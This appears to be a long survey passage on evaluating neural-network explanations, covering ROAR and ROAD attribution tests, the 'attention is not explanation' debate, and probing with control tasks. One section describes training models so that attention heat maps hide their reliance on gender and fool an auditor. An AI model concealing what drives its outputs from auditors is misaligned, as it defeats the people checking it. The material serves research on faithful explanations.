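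The three basic methods did poorly partly because of how Hooker and colleagues treated negative scores. They ranked pixels from most positive to most negative, so the last 10% had the strongest negative scores, and such pixels can also matter a great deal. On Birdsnap, networks trained on only the top 10% of pixels by Integrated Gradients reached 62.64% accuracy, and networks trained on only the bottom 10% reached 60.30%. A random 10% gave about 38%. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores first, which ranks pixels by size regardless of sign, all three methods did slightly better than random. The finding that popular methods are no better than guessing therefore applies only to rankings that keep the sign. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) also reports that ROAR's results contradict theory, and that a changed rule, which removes all the relevant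 features, brought accuracy 6% below random removal.

### Duplicate pixels

Retraining can also hide a correct attribution. Suppose two pixels, A and B, are always the same colour, white for one class and black for the other, and every other pixel is noise. A network learns to use only A, so a correct attribution method gives A the whole score. The experimenter then turns A grey in every image and trains a new network, which uses B and is still 100% accurate. The correct method therefore looks no better on ROAR than one that picked a noise pixel.

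Ordinary deletion gets this case right, because the original network has no other source of information once A is grey. ROAR measures whether the remaining pixels are enough to learn the task, not whether the original network used the missing ones. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, points out that ROAR also can't assess the explanation of a single image.

Neighbouring pixels in photographs are often near-duplicates. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) found a correlation of 0.89 between neighbouring pixels in CIFAR-10. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged the problem and recommended testing the removal of several different percentages of pixels, since accuracy should drop sharply once the last copy has gone. They also showed on artificial data that deletion without retraining has the opposite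 fault of making a bad ranking look good. They tested the worst possible ranking of 16 features, which placed the 12 useless ones ahead of the 4 informative ones. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it held until the test reached the informative features.

Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) proposed a fix for text, called Recursive ROAR, in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*. Take the review "The movie is great. I really liked it." If the method marks "great" and the experimenter masks it, a new model can still use "liked" to classify the review as positive. Recursive ROAR therefore recomputes the importance scores on the new model after each round of masking. A faithful method should now mark "liked", which the experimenter then masks too. In the two-pixel example, the second round would find B, and accuracy would fall to chance.

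Madsen and colleagues tested four importance measures on eight datasets with two kinds of language model. On a set of medical records with many redundancies, the gradient beat random masking only in the recursive version of the test. No measure was best throughout, and their ranking depended on both the model and the task. Integrated Gradients needed about 50 times as much computation as the gradient and was rarely worth it.

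### Masks that reveal the class

Another fault is that the mask, the set of positions the experimenter fills in, can leak the label and make a correct attribution look bad. For example, an image might be a row of black pixels with one white pixel, labelled "left" or "right" according to which half contains the white pixel. A perfect attribution method marks the white pixel, and the experimenter replaces it with grey. The new network learns that a grey pixel on the left means "left" and again reaches 100% accuracy. If the experimenter had used black instead, the whole row would be black and the network could only guess.

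Rong and colleagues described this leakage with an identity from information theory. Write I(a; b) for the number of bits that a reveals about b, x′ for the altered image, C for the class and M for the mask. Then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side is what the new network can learn about the class, and so what ROAR measures. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixel values once the mask is known, which is what the test is supposed to measure. The second is the information in the mask alone. The third is the part of the mask's information that the network can't recover from the image, so it cancels some or all of the leak. In the row of ten pixels, grey filling gives 1 = 0 + 1 − 0 and black filling gives 0 = 0 + 1 − 1.

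To see how much information masks leak in practice, Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks alone, with no pixel values. On CIFAR-10, it reached almost 80% accuracy with masks from SmoothGrad applied to Integrated Gradients, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images. They also trained a small network to detect which pixels had been filled with a fixed colour, and it made almost no mistakes, so a retrained classifier can easily detect the mask.

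Their fix, ROAD (remove and debias), makes the filled-in pixels hard to recognize. It estimates each missing pixel as a weighted average of its eight neighbours (1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one) and adds a little noise. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, it solves for all of them together.

The new filling made the results much more consistent. With a fixed colour and retraining, ranking eight methods by removing the most important pixels first gave almost no agreement with ranking them by removing the least important first (rank correlation −0.01). With the new filling, the correlation was 0.61. Retraining also became almost unnecessary, since rankings with and without it had a correlation of 0.84 for one order of removal and 0.94 for the other. Testing one method took 33 seconds instead of 3,903.

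ROAD also changed which methods ranked highest. Among four versions of Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad came first under both orders of removal, followed by the plain version, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Hooker and colleagues had found nearly the reverse on their three datasets. Squaring still helped Guided Backpropagation, so the change does not apply to every method. Consistent rankings may also be inaccurate, because a test with a constant bias gives consistent results too.

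Song, Cha and Seo (2023) found such a bias in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*. They processed finished saliency maps without using the network or the data. This can't add information about the network, yet it often improved the ROAR score, because ROAR favours blurry masks. The bias appeared on three datasets and under ROAD as well. Neighbouring pixels still show roughly what was there if a mask removes scattered pixels, but not if it removes a solid patch. The bias may explain some of the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which tend to remove whole objects, though Hooker and colleagues' experiment can't show how much.

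### Tests where the right pixels are known

None of these tests comes with a correct map to compare against. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021), Shah, Jain and Netrapalli started from a variant of ROAR and then built a dataset in which they knew the answer. Their variant, DiffROAR, compares the two ends of a ranking:

DiffROAR(k) = accuracy with only the top k% of pixels − accuracy with only the bottom k%

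Shah and colleagues trained a new network for each term. A random ranking gives zero on average, and a negative value means that low-scoring pixels were more useful than high-scoring ones. They ranked pixels by the gradient's size, ignoring its sign, which avoids the problem with negative pixel scores.

DiffROAR was negative for ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet whenever k was below 40%. For small fully connected networks, it was positive on photographs of house numbers and near zero on pictures of clothing. It was positive on all four datasets for networks that had undergone adversarial training, which uses images altered slightly to cause misclassification.

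DiffROAR fills the missing pixels with a fixed value, so the masks could leak label information here too. The stronger evidence comes from BlockMNIST, the dataset with a known answer. Each image stacks two blocks in random order: a handwritten 0 or 1, which is the label, and a square pattern that is the same for both classes. The networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and their predictions almost never changed when Shah and colleagues blanked out the pattern, so the networks clearly relied on the digit. Yet the gradients of ordinary networks highlighted both blocks, while those of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit.

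Shah and colleagues suspected that the gradient marks every place where a digit could appear in the dataset, not just where it appears in the given image. To test this, they trained new networks on images with the digit always in the top block. The gradients of ordinary networks then highlighted the digit and ignored the pattern. Shah and colleagues also proved a version of the result for a very wide network with one hidden layer. If the signal can appear in any of five positions and another five contain only noise, there is a best-fitting network whose gradient is equally large at all five possible signal positions and zero at the rest.

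The gradient is a valid measure of sensitivity. A digit stroke drawn over the pattern might well change the output, and the gradient reflects that. But people usually use a saliency map to see which parts of the image the network used as evidence, and for that purpose the gradient is wrong. The model-randomization test did not detect this error, because the gradient passes it.

### Training the model on incomplete inputs

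Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, disagreed with part of the case for ROAR. They argued that when an experimenter replaces some input features and a single trained model's output changes, there is no doubt that the replacement caused the change. They added that a model trained on such inputs would be a different model.

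They still thought off-distribution inputs were a problem, for another reason. Suppose a language model learns to classify single words as positive or negative, and the experimenter replaces the word with a mask symbol. That symbol was absent from the task's training data, so the model's response to it depends largely on the starting weights and other chance factors in training. An importance score that compares the outputs for the word and the mask symbol partly measures those factors, but users expect it to reflect what the model learned from data.

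To solve this, they added to the training data a copy of each example with most of its words masked at random. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets but raised it by up to 22.9 points on masked text. Comprehensiveness, a common score for explanations, is the confidence a model loses when the experimenter removes the most important words. For explanations found by the same search procedure, it was up to 24 points lower in the new models. Ordinary models had scored well partly because masked text easily pushed their confidence to an extreme.

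The search drew random sets of words and kept whichever set scored best. It beat LIME, a popular method that fits a linear model to the network's responses to altered inputs, in nine of ten comparisons on sufficiency. Sufficiency measures how much of the model's confidence remains when it is given only the chosen words. Random search optimizes this score directly, so its success doesn't prove that it explains the model better, but it is a useful baseline for any method that gets a high score.

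Other researchers have also replaced full retraining with some exposure to incomplete inputs. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) fine-tunes a language model once on masked text, then follows the steps of Recursive ROAR without retraining, checking at each step that the masked input is still in distribution. But the explanation is then of the fine-tuned model, which may not be the one people use. Some networks may not need training on incomplete inputs. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) compared a ResNet-50 with a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and can leave some out. Training with half the patches missing changed the ResNet's response to missing patches considerably but hardly changed the transformer's.

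More recent tests are designed so that the correct answer is known. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) uses networks with a backdoor, a planted pattern that controls the prediction. It replaces the pixels that a method marks with those from the clean image instead of deleting them, which reduces leakage through the mask. *F-Fidelity* (2024) makes an attribution method worse in stages by adding random changes, so the correct order of the versions is known. Its score recovered that order better than earlier scores did on images, text and time series. This is good evidence that the score can detect added noise, but ranking two different methods is harder because their maps may differ in sharpness or in the use of negative values as well as in quality.

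### Which rankings hold

No complete ranking of attribution methods holds across these benchmarks. The most consistent result is that the gradient performs poorly in ordinary image classifiers. It came last of three methods in Samek and colleagues' test, did worse than random in ROAR when pixels were ranked by signed gradient, and had negative DiffROAR values for ResNets. It also fails on BlockMNIST, which involves no deletion or retraining. These results narrow the claim that pixels with larger gradients matter more to a prediction. The claim seems to hold for adversarially trained networks and for some simple tasks, such as those where the evidence is always in the same place.

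Whether SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad are the best methods is contested. They led by a wide margin in ROAR on three large datasets, but both ranked below plain Integrated Gradients in ROAD on CIFAR-10, and the bias toward blurry masks plausibly explains some of their lead. The order of the gradient and Integrated Gradients is not stable either. The gradient did better in ROAR on all three datasets with 90% of pixels removed, but in Madsen and colleagues' text experiments, the best method varied with the task.

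Which attribution method does better can depend on the percentage of pixels removed. Binder and colleagues found that Guided Backpropagation beat the gradient when they blurred a few regions. In ROAR, Guided Backpropagation also does better on all three datasets with 10% of pixels removed, but the gradient does better on ImageNet and Birdsnap with 90% removed.

Insertion and deletion remain the standard benchmarks, according to *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025), and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls ROAR one of the more defensible tests because it controls for off-distribution images. Some researchers now take more care over what replaces the removed pixels. *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its scores over black, average-coloured and blurred replacements, so that no single choice decides the result. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026)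 reports that accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to about 30% after its method removed half the pixels, a larger drop than for any rival method, and concludes that its method identifies the network's important features most accurately. That conclusion is too strong, because Song and colleagues found that a method can improve its ROAR score without containing any more information about the network.

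## Attention weights as explanations

A network computes *attention weights* as a step in making its prediction, whereas attribution methods such as Integrated Gradients require extra calculations on the trained network. Researchers often displayed attention weights as a heat map over a text and took the most heavily weighted words to be the reasons for the prediction. In 2019, several groups tested this interpretation by changing the weights, but they disagreed about what the results meant.

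### The formula and its appeal

The early studies mostly used text classifiers in which an encoder turns T words into T lists of numbers, called hidden states, h₁ to h_T. The attention layer scores how well each hidden state matches a query Q, which in a question-answering task represents the question. It then converts the scores into weights:

αₜ = exp(score(hₜ, Q)) / Σₛ exp(score(hₛ, Q))

The weights are positive and add up to one. The output layer, with weights θ, receives only the weighted average of the hidden states, and a function σ turns the result into a probability:

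ŷ = σ(θ · Σₜ αₜhₜ)

An attention weight applies to the hidden state at a word's position, not to the word itself. The usual encoder was a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions, so each hidden state can contain information about every other word. If "waste" in a film review has a weight of 0.8, the hidden state at that position makes up four fifths of the weighted average, but this is not enough to conclude that the word "waste" made the model classify the review as negative.

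If the encoder has spread the evidence so evenly that θ · hₜ lies between −5 and −4.5 at every position, any weighted average also lies in that range, and the probability of a positive review stays between 0.7% and 1.1%. The attention weights could then shift to highlight any word in a heat map with almost no change in the prediction.

### Different weights with the same output

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, trained BiLSTM models on ten datasets. The tasks included judging film reviews, sorting news, finding diagnoses in hospital records and answering questions. For comparison, they also trained simpler models in which each hidden state depends on only one word.

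"Attention is not Explanation" first compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient and the change in output when the word was left out. It measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.4 means that the rankings agree on 70% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. For the BiLSTMs, the average τ between attention and gradient ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the dataset and class. For the simpler models, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.84.

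Unimportant words ranked in arbitrary order could lower τ even if the rankings agree on the few words that matter. Jain and Wallace acknowledged this but noted that the same noise should also have lowered the agreement between the gradient and leave-one-out scores, which was generally much higher. They did not treat either of those scores as the truth. The gradient has failed on image classifiers, so low agreement alone can't show which measure is wrong.

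They then changed the weights while keeping the hidden states fixed. For one negative film review, the model gave a 0.01 probability of a positive label, and "waste" had a high weight. Shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of 0.006. For each text, they also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that kept the output within 0.01 of its original value, or 0.05 for question answering. For the film review, the search moved the emphasis to "was", and the prediction was still 0.01. They measured the difference between two sets of weights by the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), which is 0 for identical sets and about 0.69 for sets with no overlap. Many texts in every dataset had alternative weights with a JSD close to that maximum.

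Records of patients with diabetes were an exception, because changing their attention weights did change the prediction. Jain and Wallace suggested that a few words in these records are strong evidence for the diagnosis. They still concluded that standard attention does not provide meaningful explanations.

### Removing the highest weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set a lower standard by asking only whether the weights show which hidden states matter to the layers after attention, regardless of which words those states represent. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to one, and checked whether the classifier's decision changed. The classifiers sorted questions by topic or predicted review ratings.

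Removing the highest weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one, and when it didn't, the two weights tended to be nearly equal. But in 84% to 90% of documents, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the decision. These figures are for models that attend to whole sentences, typically ten or fewer per document. The result is weak evidence against attention weights as explanations, because a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, and any one of them is enough to classify it.

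Comparing rankings deals with this problem, since redundant sentences make every ranking look worse. Serrano and Smith removed hidden states one at a time until the decision changed, in order of either attention weight or the gradient with respect to that weight. In all 16 models with an encoder, the gradient order needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. The attention order still tended to do better than a random order. In models without an encoder, where hidden states don't mix information from different words, it did about as well as the gradient order or better. Both 2019 studies therefore suggest that this mixing in the encoder is a main reason why attention is misleading.

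### The missing controls

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to the search for alternative weights. A trained network computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the model, and it might never produce the weights that the search found. The search also treated each text separately, which gave it a lot of freedom. For an average film review in the dataset, which has 179 words, it could adjust 179 weights and had to preserve only one output.

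Wiegreffe and Pinter ran four controls on six of the datasets, all with two classes. One control replaced the learned weights with equal weights and retrained the model. The F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on one news dataset and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the other. Attention contributes almost nothing on these datasets, so changing it predictably has little effect. One of the two had also given the lowest correlation between attention and the gradient, 0.08. Wiegreffe and Pinter excluded both from their other tests.

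Another control measured how much attention weights vary between eight models that differ only in their random starting weights. The attention weights were stable for short film reviews but varied widely for patients without diabetes, so finding very different attention weights that give the same prediction is less surprising for those patients.

They also trained complete adversarial models in place of the search on single texts. Each had to imitate the original model's predictions on the whole training set while keeping its attention weights as different as possible:

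loss = difference in predictions − λ × difference in attention

A larger λ puts more weight on making the adversary's attention differ from the original model's. On long film reviews (IMDb), an adversary reached a JSD of 0.615 with an F1 score of 0.905, as good as the original. On the diabetes data, an adversary with a JSD of 0.409 kept the original score of 0.775, but the score fell to 0.690 for one with a JSD of 0.646. A trained model can therefore be accurate with very different attention, though Jain and Wallace's search made such attention seem considerably easier to find than it is.

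The fourth control took attention weights from one model and fixed them in a simpler model that processes each word separately. If the weights mark informative words, they should help the simpler model. The table gives F1 scores, with short film reviews in the column headed SST:

| Model and weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
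| LSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Word-by-word, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Word-by-word, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Word-by-word, weights from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Word-by-word, weights from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simpler model did better with the original LSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself, so the LSTM's weights are not arbitrary. On both sets of film reviews, it did worse with the adversary's weights than with equal weights. The diabetes result is harder to interpret because the adversary used there was less accurate than the original LSTM.

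This last control shows that ordinary attention tends to fall on words that are informative about the label, but not that the LSTM relied on those words. The IMDb adversary classified reviews as well as the original while attending to positions that were poor guides for a word-by-word model, presumably because its hidden states at those positions contained information from other parts of the review. This supports Jain and Wallace's warning about heat maps. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) adds that without knowing the plausible explanations for a dataset, nobody can tell whether a set of weights far from the original is a trick or a second valid explanation.

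The controls narrowed the original conclusion. Insensitivity to the weights is evidence against attention as an explanation only on tasks where the model needs attention, and how far the weights can change without affecting the prediction varies by dataset. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a heat map may be acceptable as a plausible rationale even if it does not faithfully describe the computation. They agreed that their adversarial models should make anyone looking for the one true explanation cautious. Jain and Wallace, who revised their paper after an online discussion with them, acknowledge that a prediction may have several plausible explanations and that their alternative weights might be unlikely under the attention layer.

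### Training a model to hide what it uses

An auditor might use attention to check whether a hiring model relies on gender. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, showed how a developer could defeat such an audit. They chose a set of words, such as "she" and "Mr", and added a penalty to the training objective:

penalty = −λ log(1 − total attention on the chosen words)

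The penalty is 2.3λ when 90% of the attention is on those words and 0.01λ when 1% is. It discourages the model from attending to the words but not from using them.

One task was to identify the gender of the person in a biography, with labels based entirely on pronouns. BERT reached 100% accuracy with the pronouns and 72.8% without them. After training with a penalty on attention to the pronouns, its average attention to them fell from 80.8% to less than 0.001%, yet it was still 99.9% accurate, so it must have been using them. The method worked less well on a sentiment task, where a BiLSTM's accuracy fell from 76.9% to about 61%.

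Pruthi and colleagues found two ways for information from the pronouns to reach the classifier. In a BiLSTM, it moves into neighbouring hidden states before the attention layer. When they set the weights on the pronouns to exactly zero after training, the model still classified over 99% of biographies correctly. A model without an encoder can't move information between words this way, and its accuracy fell to about 50% in the same test. It had instead learned much larger vectors for the pronouns, which offset their small weights. A vector of length 100 with a weight of 0.01 adds as much to the average as one of length 2 with a weight of 0.5.

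They then showed heat maps to three graduate students, who judged whether gender had influenced the classification of a person as a physician or a surgeon. The students answered yes for 66% of predictions with ordinary attention and for none with the manipulated attention, although both models relied on gender. Three people are a very small sample, but the accuracy results alone show that low attention to a word does not prove that a model ignores it. The experiment does not show that models hide information this way without the penalty.

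### Tests on large transformers

A large transformer has hundreds of attention heads, each with its own weights. Each head multiplies its weights by *value vectors*, which it computes from the tokens' current representations, and adds the results. A token's effect therefore depends on the length and direction of its value vector as well as on its weight. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, combined the three. If vⱼ is token j's value vector after the head's output transformation and o is the attention layer's output, the contribution of token j is

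cⱼ = αⱼ × (‖vⱼ‖ / ‖o‖) × cos(o, vⱼ)

The cosine is positive if the token pushes in the direction of the output and negative if it pushes against it.

Researchers tested four ways of ranking tokens in four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They set the value vectors of high-ranked or low-ranked tokens to zero and measured how much worse the models predicted text. Ranking by raw attention was the least reliable, and ranking by contribution weights was the most reliable. In Llama-3.1-8B, attention alone explained 5.5% of the variance in contributions across all tokens and 45% when the first token was excluded. Attention and direction together explained 83% with the first token excluded.

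Many heads give the first token a large share of their attention whatever it is, a pattern called an attention sink, so a large weight on the first token doesn't show that the model bases its answer on that word. The sink still affects the model's output. Its value vector tends to point away from those of other tokens, and predictions got worse when Cunningham and Muça Cirone shrank it.

Patching experiments give similar results on a smaller scale. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) examines a small transformer trained on a number theory problem, whose inputs are numbered positions. Position 31 received almost no attention, but patching it had the largest effect on the output. Position 11, one of the two most attended, was not among the ten with the largest effects. Attention did correctly indicate that prime-numbered positions mattered most as a group.

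Attention may also fail to distinguish success from failure. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) tested a language model that was told not to use a certain word. Average attention to the words "Do not" was 0.006 whether or not the model obeyed, and average attention to the forbidden word was 0.012 when it obeyed and 0.011 when it didn't. These averages cover all heads and could conceal a difference in a few of them.

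### What a large weight is evidence for

Validation checks have overturned the general claim that a large attention weight identifies the reason for a prediction. A large weight does show that a layer drew heavily on one position, and in models that don't mix information between words before the attention layer, it is a reasonable guide to which words matter. In other models, a claim that a word influenced the prediction needs support from an intervention.

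Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, combined attention weights with ablation. In one of the models they tested, Phi-3.5-mini, the average attention over all heads poorly predicted the effect of removing parts of a prompt. They therefore removed random parts of 2,000 training prompts, 32 times each, and used the results to learn how much to rely on each head. On new prompts, the weighted sum of attention was about as accurate as methods that run many ablations for every prompt, and computing it took less than half the time of one run of the model. It worked almost as well when the training prompts came from a general collection instead of the task at hand.

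Attention can therefore predict influence accurately and with little compute once ablations have shown which heads to trust in a given model. Many researchers still skip the ablations. *LLMs Explain't* (2026) notes that many studies treat raw weights as a measure of one token's influence on another, and that popular visualization tools encourage this.

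## Probes and control tasks

A probe's accuracy depends on what the probe can learn as well as on what the network has learned. In the late 2010s, researchers often credited high accuracy to the network alone and took it as evidence that language models represent grammar.

### Why high accuracy looked convincing

Most of this work uses two grammatical tasks. In part-of-speech tagging, the probe labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. In dependency prediction, it predicts which word each word depends on. In "The dog chased a cat", for example, "dog" is a noun and depends on "chased".

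Probes did well at such tasks on networks trained only to translate or to predict words, without any grammatical labels. But the probes themselves were trained on such labels, often for hundreds of thousands of words, and a flexible probe can learn the task from them. A probe's success therefore may not mean that the network had learned grammar, though that was a natural conclusion.

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, tested this by comparing an untrained network, or random encoder, with recurrent networks (LSTMs) trained on four tasks, including translation and language modelling. Their probe had one hidden layer of 1,000 units. With all the labelled data, the random encoder came within 3 percentage points of the best trained network on part-of-speech tagging. It came within 8 points on a harder task with 1,327 tags, which describe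 how a word can combine with its neighbours.

When Zhang and Bowman gave the probes only 1% of the labelled sentences, the random encoder fell behind every trained network and even behind a rule that gives each word its most frequent tag. The best trained network lost only 2 points on part-of-speech tagging.

Zhang and Bowman (2018) suspected that the probe was memorizing combinations of neighbouring words and their tags. A random LSTM mixes neighbouring words into each hidden state but preserves enough information to identify them. They tested this by training probes to name a nearby word from a single hidden state, and these probes did better on the random encoder than on any trained network. Training had taught the networks something about grammar, but high probe accuracy with plenty of labelled data was therefore poor evidence of it.

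### Random labels for words

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) keeps the network and changes the task, the reverse of testing a probe on a random encoder. Its control task for part-of-speech tagging randomly gives each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 tags and uses that tag wherever the word occurs. "Dog" might be a preposition in every sentence and "quickly" a determiner. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can only learn them by identifying each word and memorizing its label. In the control task for dependencies, each word is randomly assigned to point always to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last.

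They defined a probe's selectivity as

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose a test contains 1,000 words. A linear probe tags 972 correctly and gets 712 right on the control task, so its selectivity is 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer gets 973 and 928 right, for a selectivity of 4.5. The second probe is slightly more accurate, but it learns arbitrary labels almost as well as real ones, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about the network.

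These are the percentages that Hewitt and Liang found for the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018 with an embedding layer, which represents each word without its context, and two LSTM layers above it. The table adds their results for dependencies, where a bilinear probe, which scores pairs of words, takes the place of the linear one:

| Probe | Tagging | Control | Selectivity | Dependencies | Control | Selectivity |
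|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or bilinear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| One hidden layer, adjusted for selectivity | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 | 90.5 | 84.3 | 6.2 |

Even the linear probe memorized a great deal. For tagging, Hewitt and Liang made the multilayer probe more selective by shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, which reduced accuracy very little. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular way to constrain probes, but it didn't reliably make them more selective.

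Low selectivity means that a probe's accuracy can't rule out memorization, but doesn't prove that the probe memorized the real task.

Selectivity also changed a comparison between layers. Several earlier studies had found that ELMo's first LSTM layer was better than its second for part-of-speech tagging. The linear probe was more accurate on the first layer (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggested that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which is closer to the input, so the probe there may rely more on word identity and less on a representation of grammar. On dependencies, however, the bilinear probe was slightly less selective on the second layer than on the first (6.2 against 6.7).

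The linear probe had the same design on both layers, but its control accuracy was about 71% on the first and 65% on the second. Control accuracy therefore measures more than the probe's capacity to learn. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reported the same problem with a method that reads out tags by prompting the language model. The method scored 74.5% on the control task, which made it look like the least selective method, although other tests indicated the opposite. Its control accuracy dropped when the language model had random weights, so the score came partly from the trained model.

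### What a perfect probe would find

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the idea that a good probe should be bad at memorizing. They defined the goal of probing as measuring mutual information, the number of bits by which the activations R reduce uncertainty about the tag T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag before seeing the activations, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Nobody can compute H(T | R) exactly, but a probe's cross-entropy, which is its average error in bits, is never below it. Every probe therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information. The probe with the lowest cross-entropy gives the tightest bound, so on this view there is no reason to prefer a simple probe.

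The best solution to a control task is a lookup table that stores each word's label and guesses the most common label for new words. Choosing probes by selectivity therefore penalizes memorization, which Pimentel and colleagues consider a normal part of knowing a language. They also object that the control task removes ambiguity, since it always gives "love" the same label even though the word can be a noun or a verb in English.

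Hewitt and Liang argued that less selective probes can misrepresent the network. Their multilayer probe often mistook words like "Systems" in a company's name for plurals, perhaps because it could combine separate clues in a way that a linear probe could not. Pimentel and colleagues replied that the multilayer probe made fewer errors overall, so a researcher who used the linear probe would misread the network more often.

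The more damaging part of their argument applies to all probing, including their own. According to the data-processing inequality, no function g can add information about T to its input:

I(T; g(X)) ≤ I(T; X)

Let S be a sentence and BERT(S) its activations. If no two sentences give exactly the same activations, which is a mild assumption for lists of real numbers, then some function BERT⁻¹ recovers the sentence from them. Applying the inequality once in each direction gives

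I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S)) ≥ I(T; BERT⁻¹(BERT(S))) = I(T; S)

The first and last terms are the same, so all of them are equal. BERT's activations therefore contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, and a researcher can know this without running an experiment. The same proof works for a random network that gives every sentence different activations. An encrypted sentence also keeps all the information about its grammar, although nobody could pick out the nouns without the key.

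If presence means mutual information, we can't infer anything about what a network learned from the presence of grammar. A useful claim has to be about how easily a probe can extract the property, for example with a given type of probe and amount of data. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledged this interpretation and called for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction, but did not offer one.

They proposed a baseline, called a control function, that removes context from the activations and keeps only the word's identity. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. A probe on BERT reduced this to 0.23 bits, and a probe on the baseline, fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence, reduced it to 0.39. BERT's gain over the baseline was 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the total. For parts of speech, BERT did better than fastText in only five of eleven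 languages. For dependency labels, it did better in all eleven, but by at most 12%.

In theory, BERT can't contain less information than the word alone, so the negative gains in the other six languages must come from imperfect probes and limited data. These negative gains show that even the strongest available probe partly measures how easy the information is to extract. The small gains also show that part-of-speech tagging is a poor test of whether a model understands sentence structure, since most words are not very ambiguous.

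### Measuring the effort a probe needs

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a way to measure how easily a probe can extract labels from activations. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the activations, but only the sender has the labels. The measure is the number of bits the sender needs to transmit all the labels. If the labels follow a simple pattern in the activations, a probe soon learns to predict them well, and the message is short.

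In their online code, the sender divides the data into S blocks. The receiver has no probe at first, so the sender transmits the t₁ labels of the first block at full cost. Both sides then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to shorten the message for the second. They retrain on everything sent so far before each new block. With K possible labels, the total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(yᵢ₊₁ | xᵢ₊₁), for i from 1 to S − 1

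where xᵢ and yᵢ are the activations and labels of block i, and pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks.

For example, eight words with four possible tags might be sent in blocks of two, two and four. The first block takes 2 bits per word, or 4 bits. If the tags follow a clear pattern, the probe might give the correct tag a probability of 1/2 for each word in the second block (1 bit each) and 0.9 in the third (0.15 bits each), for a total of about 6.6 bits. If the probe has to memorize the labels, those probabilities might be 1/4 and 1/2, for a total of 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 bits. Both probes could reach the same accuracy after training on all eight words, but the code length also reflects how quickly each one learned.

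Voita and Titov applied this to ELMo with a probe that had two hidden layers. On the embedding layer, the probe was more accurate on the control task than on real tags (96.3% against 93.7%), so its selectivity was negative. However, the random labels took 302 kilobits to transmit and the real ones took 173. Across ten probe settings, accuracy was higher on the control task in eight, but the code was always shorter for the real labels.

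A second version of the code counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights and removes units the probe doesn't need. On the first LSTM layer, the probe for real tags kept 55 and 35 units in its two hidden layers, compared with 272 and 260 for the control task.

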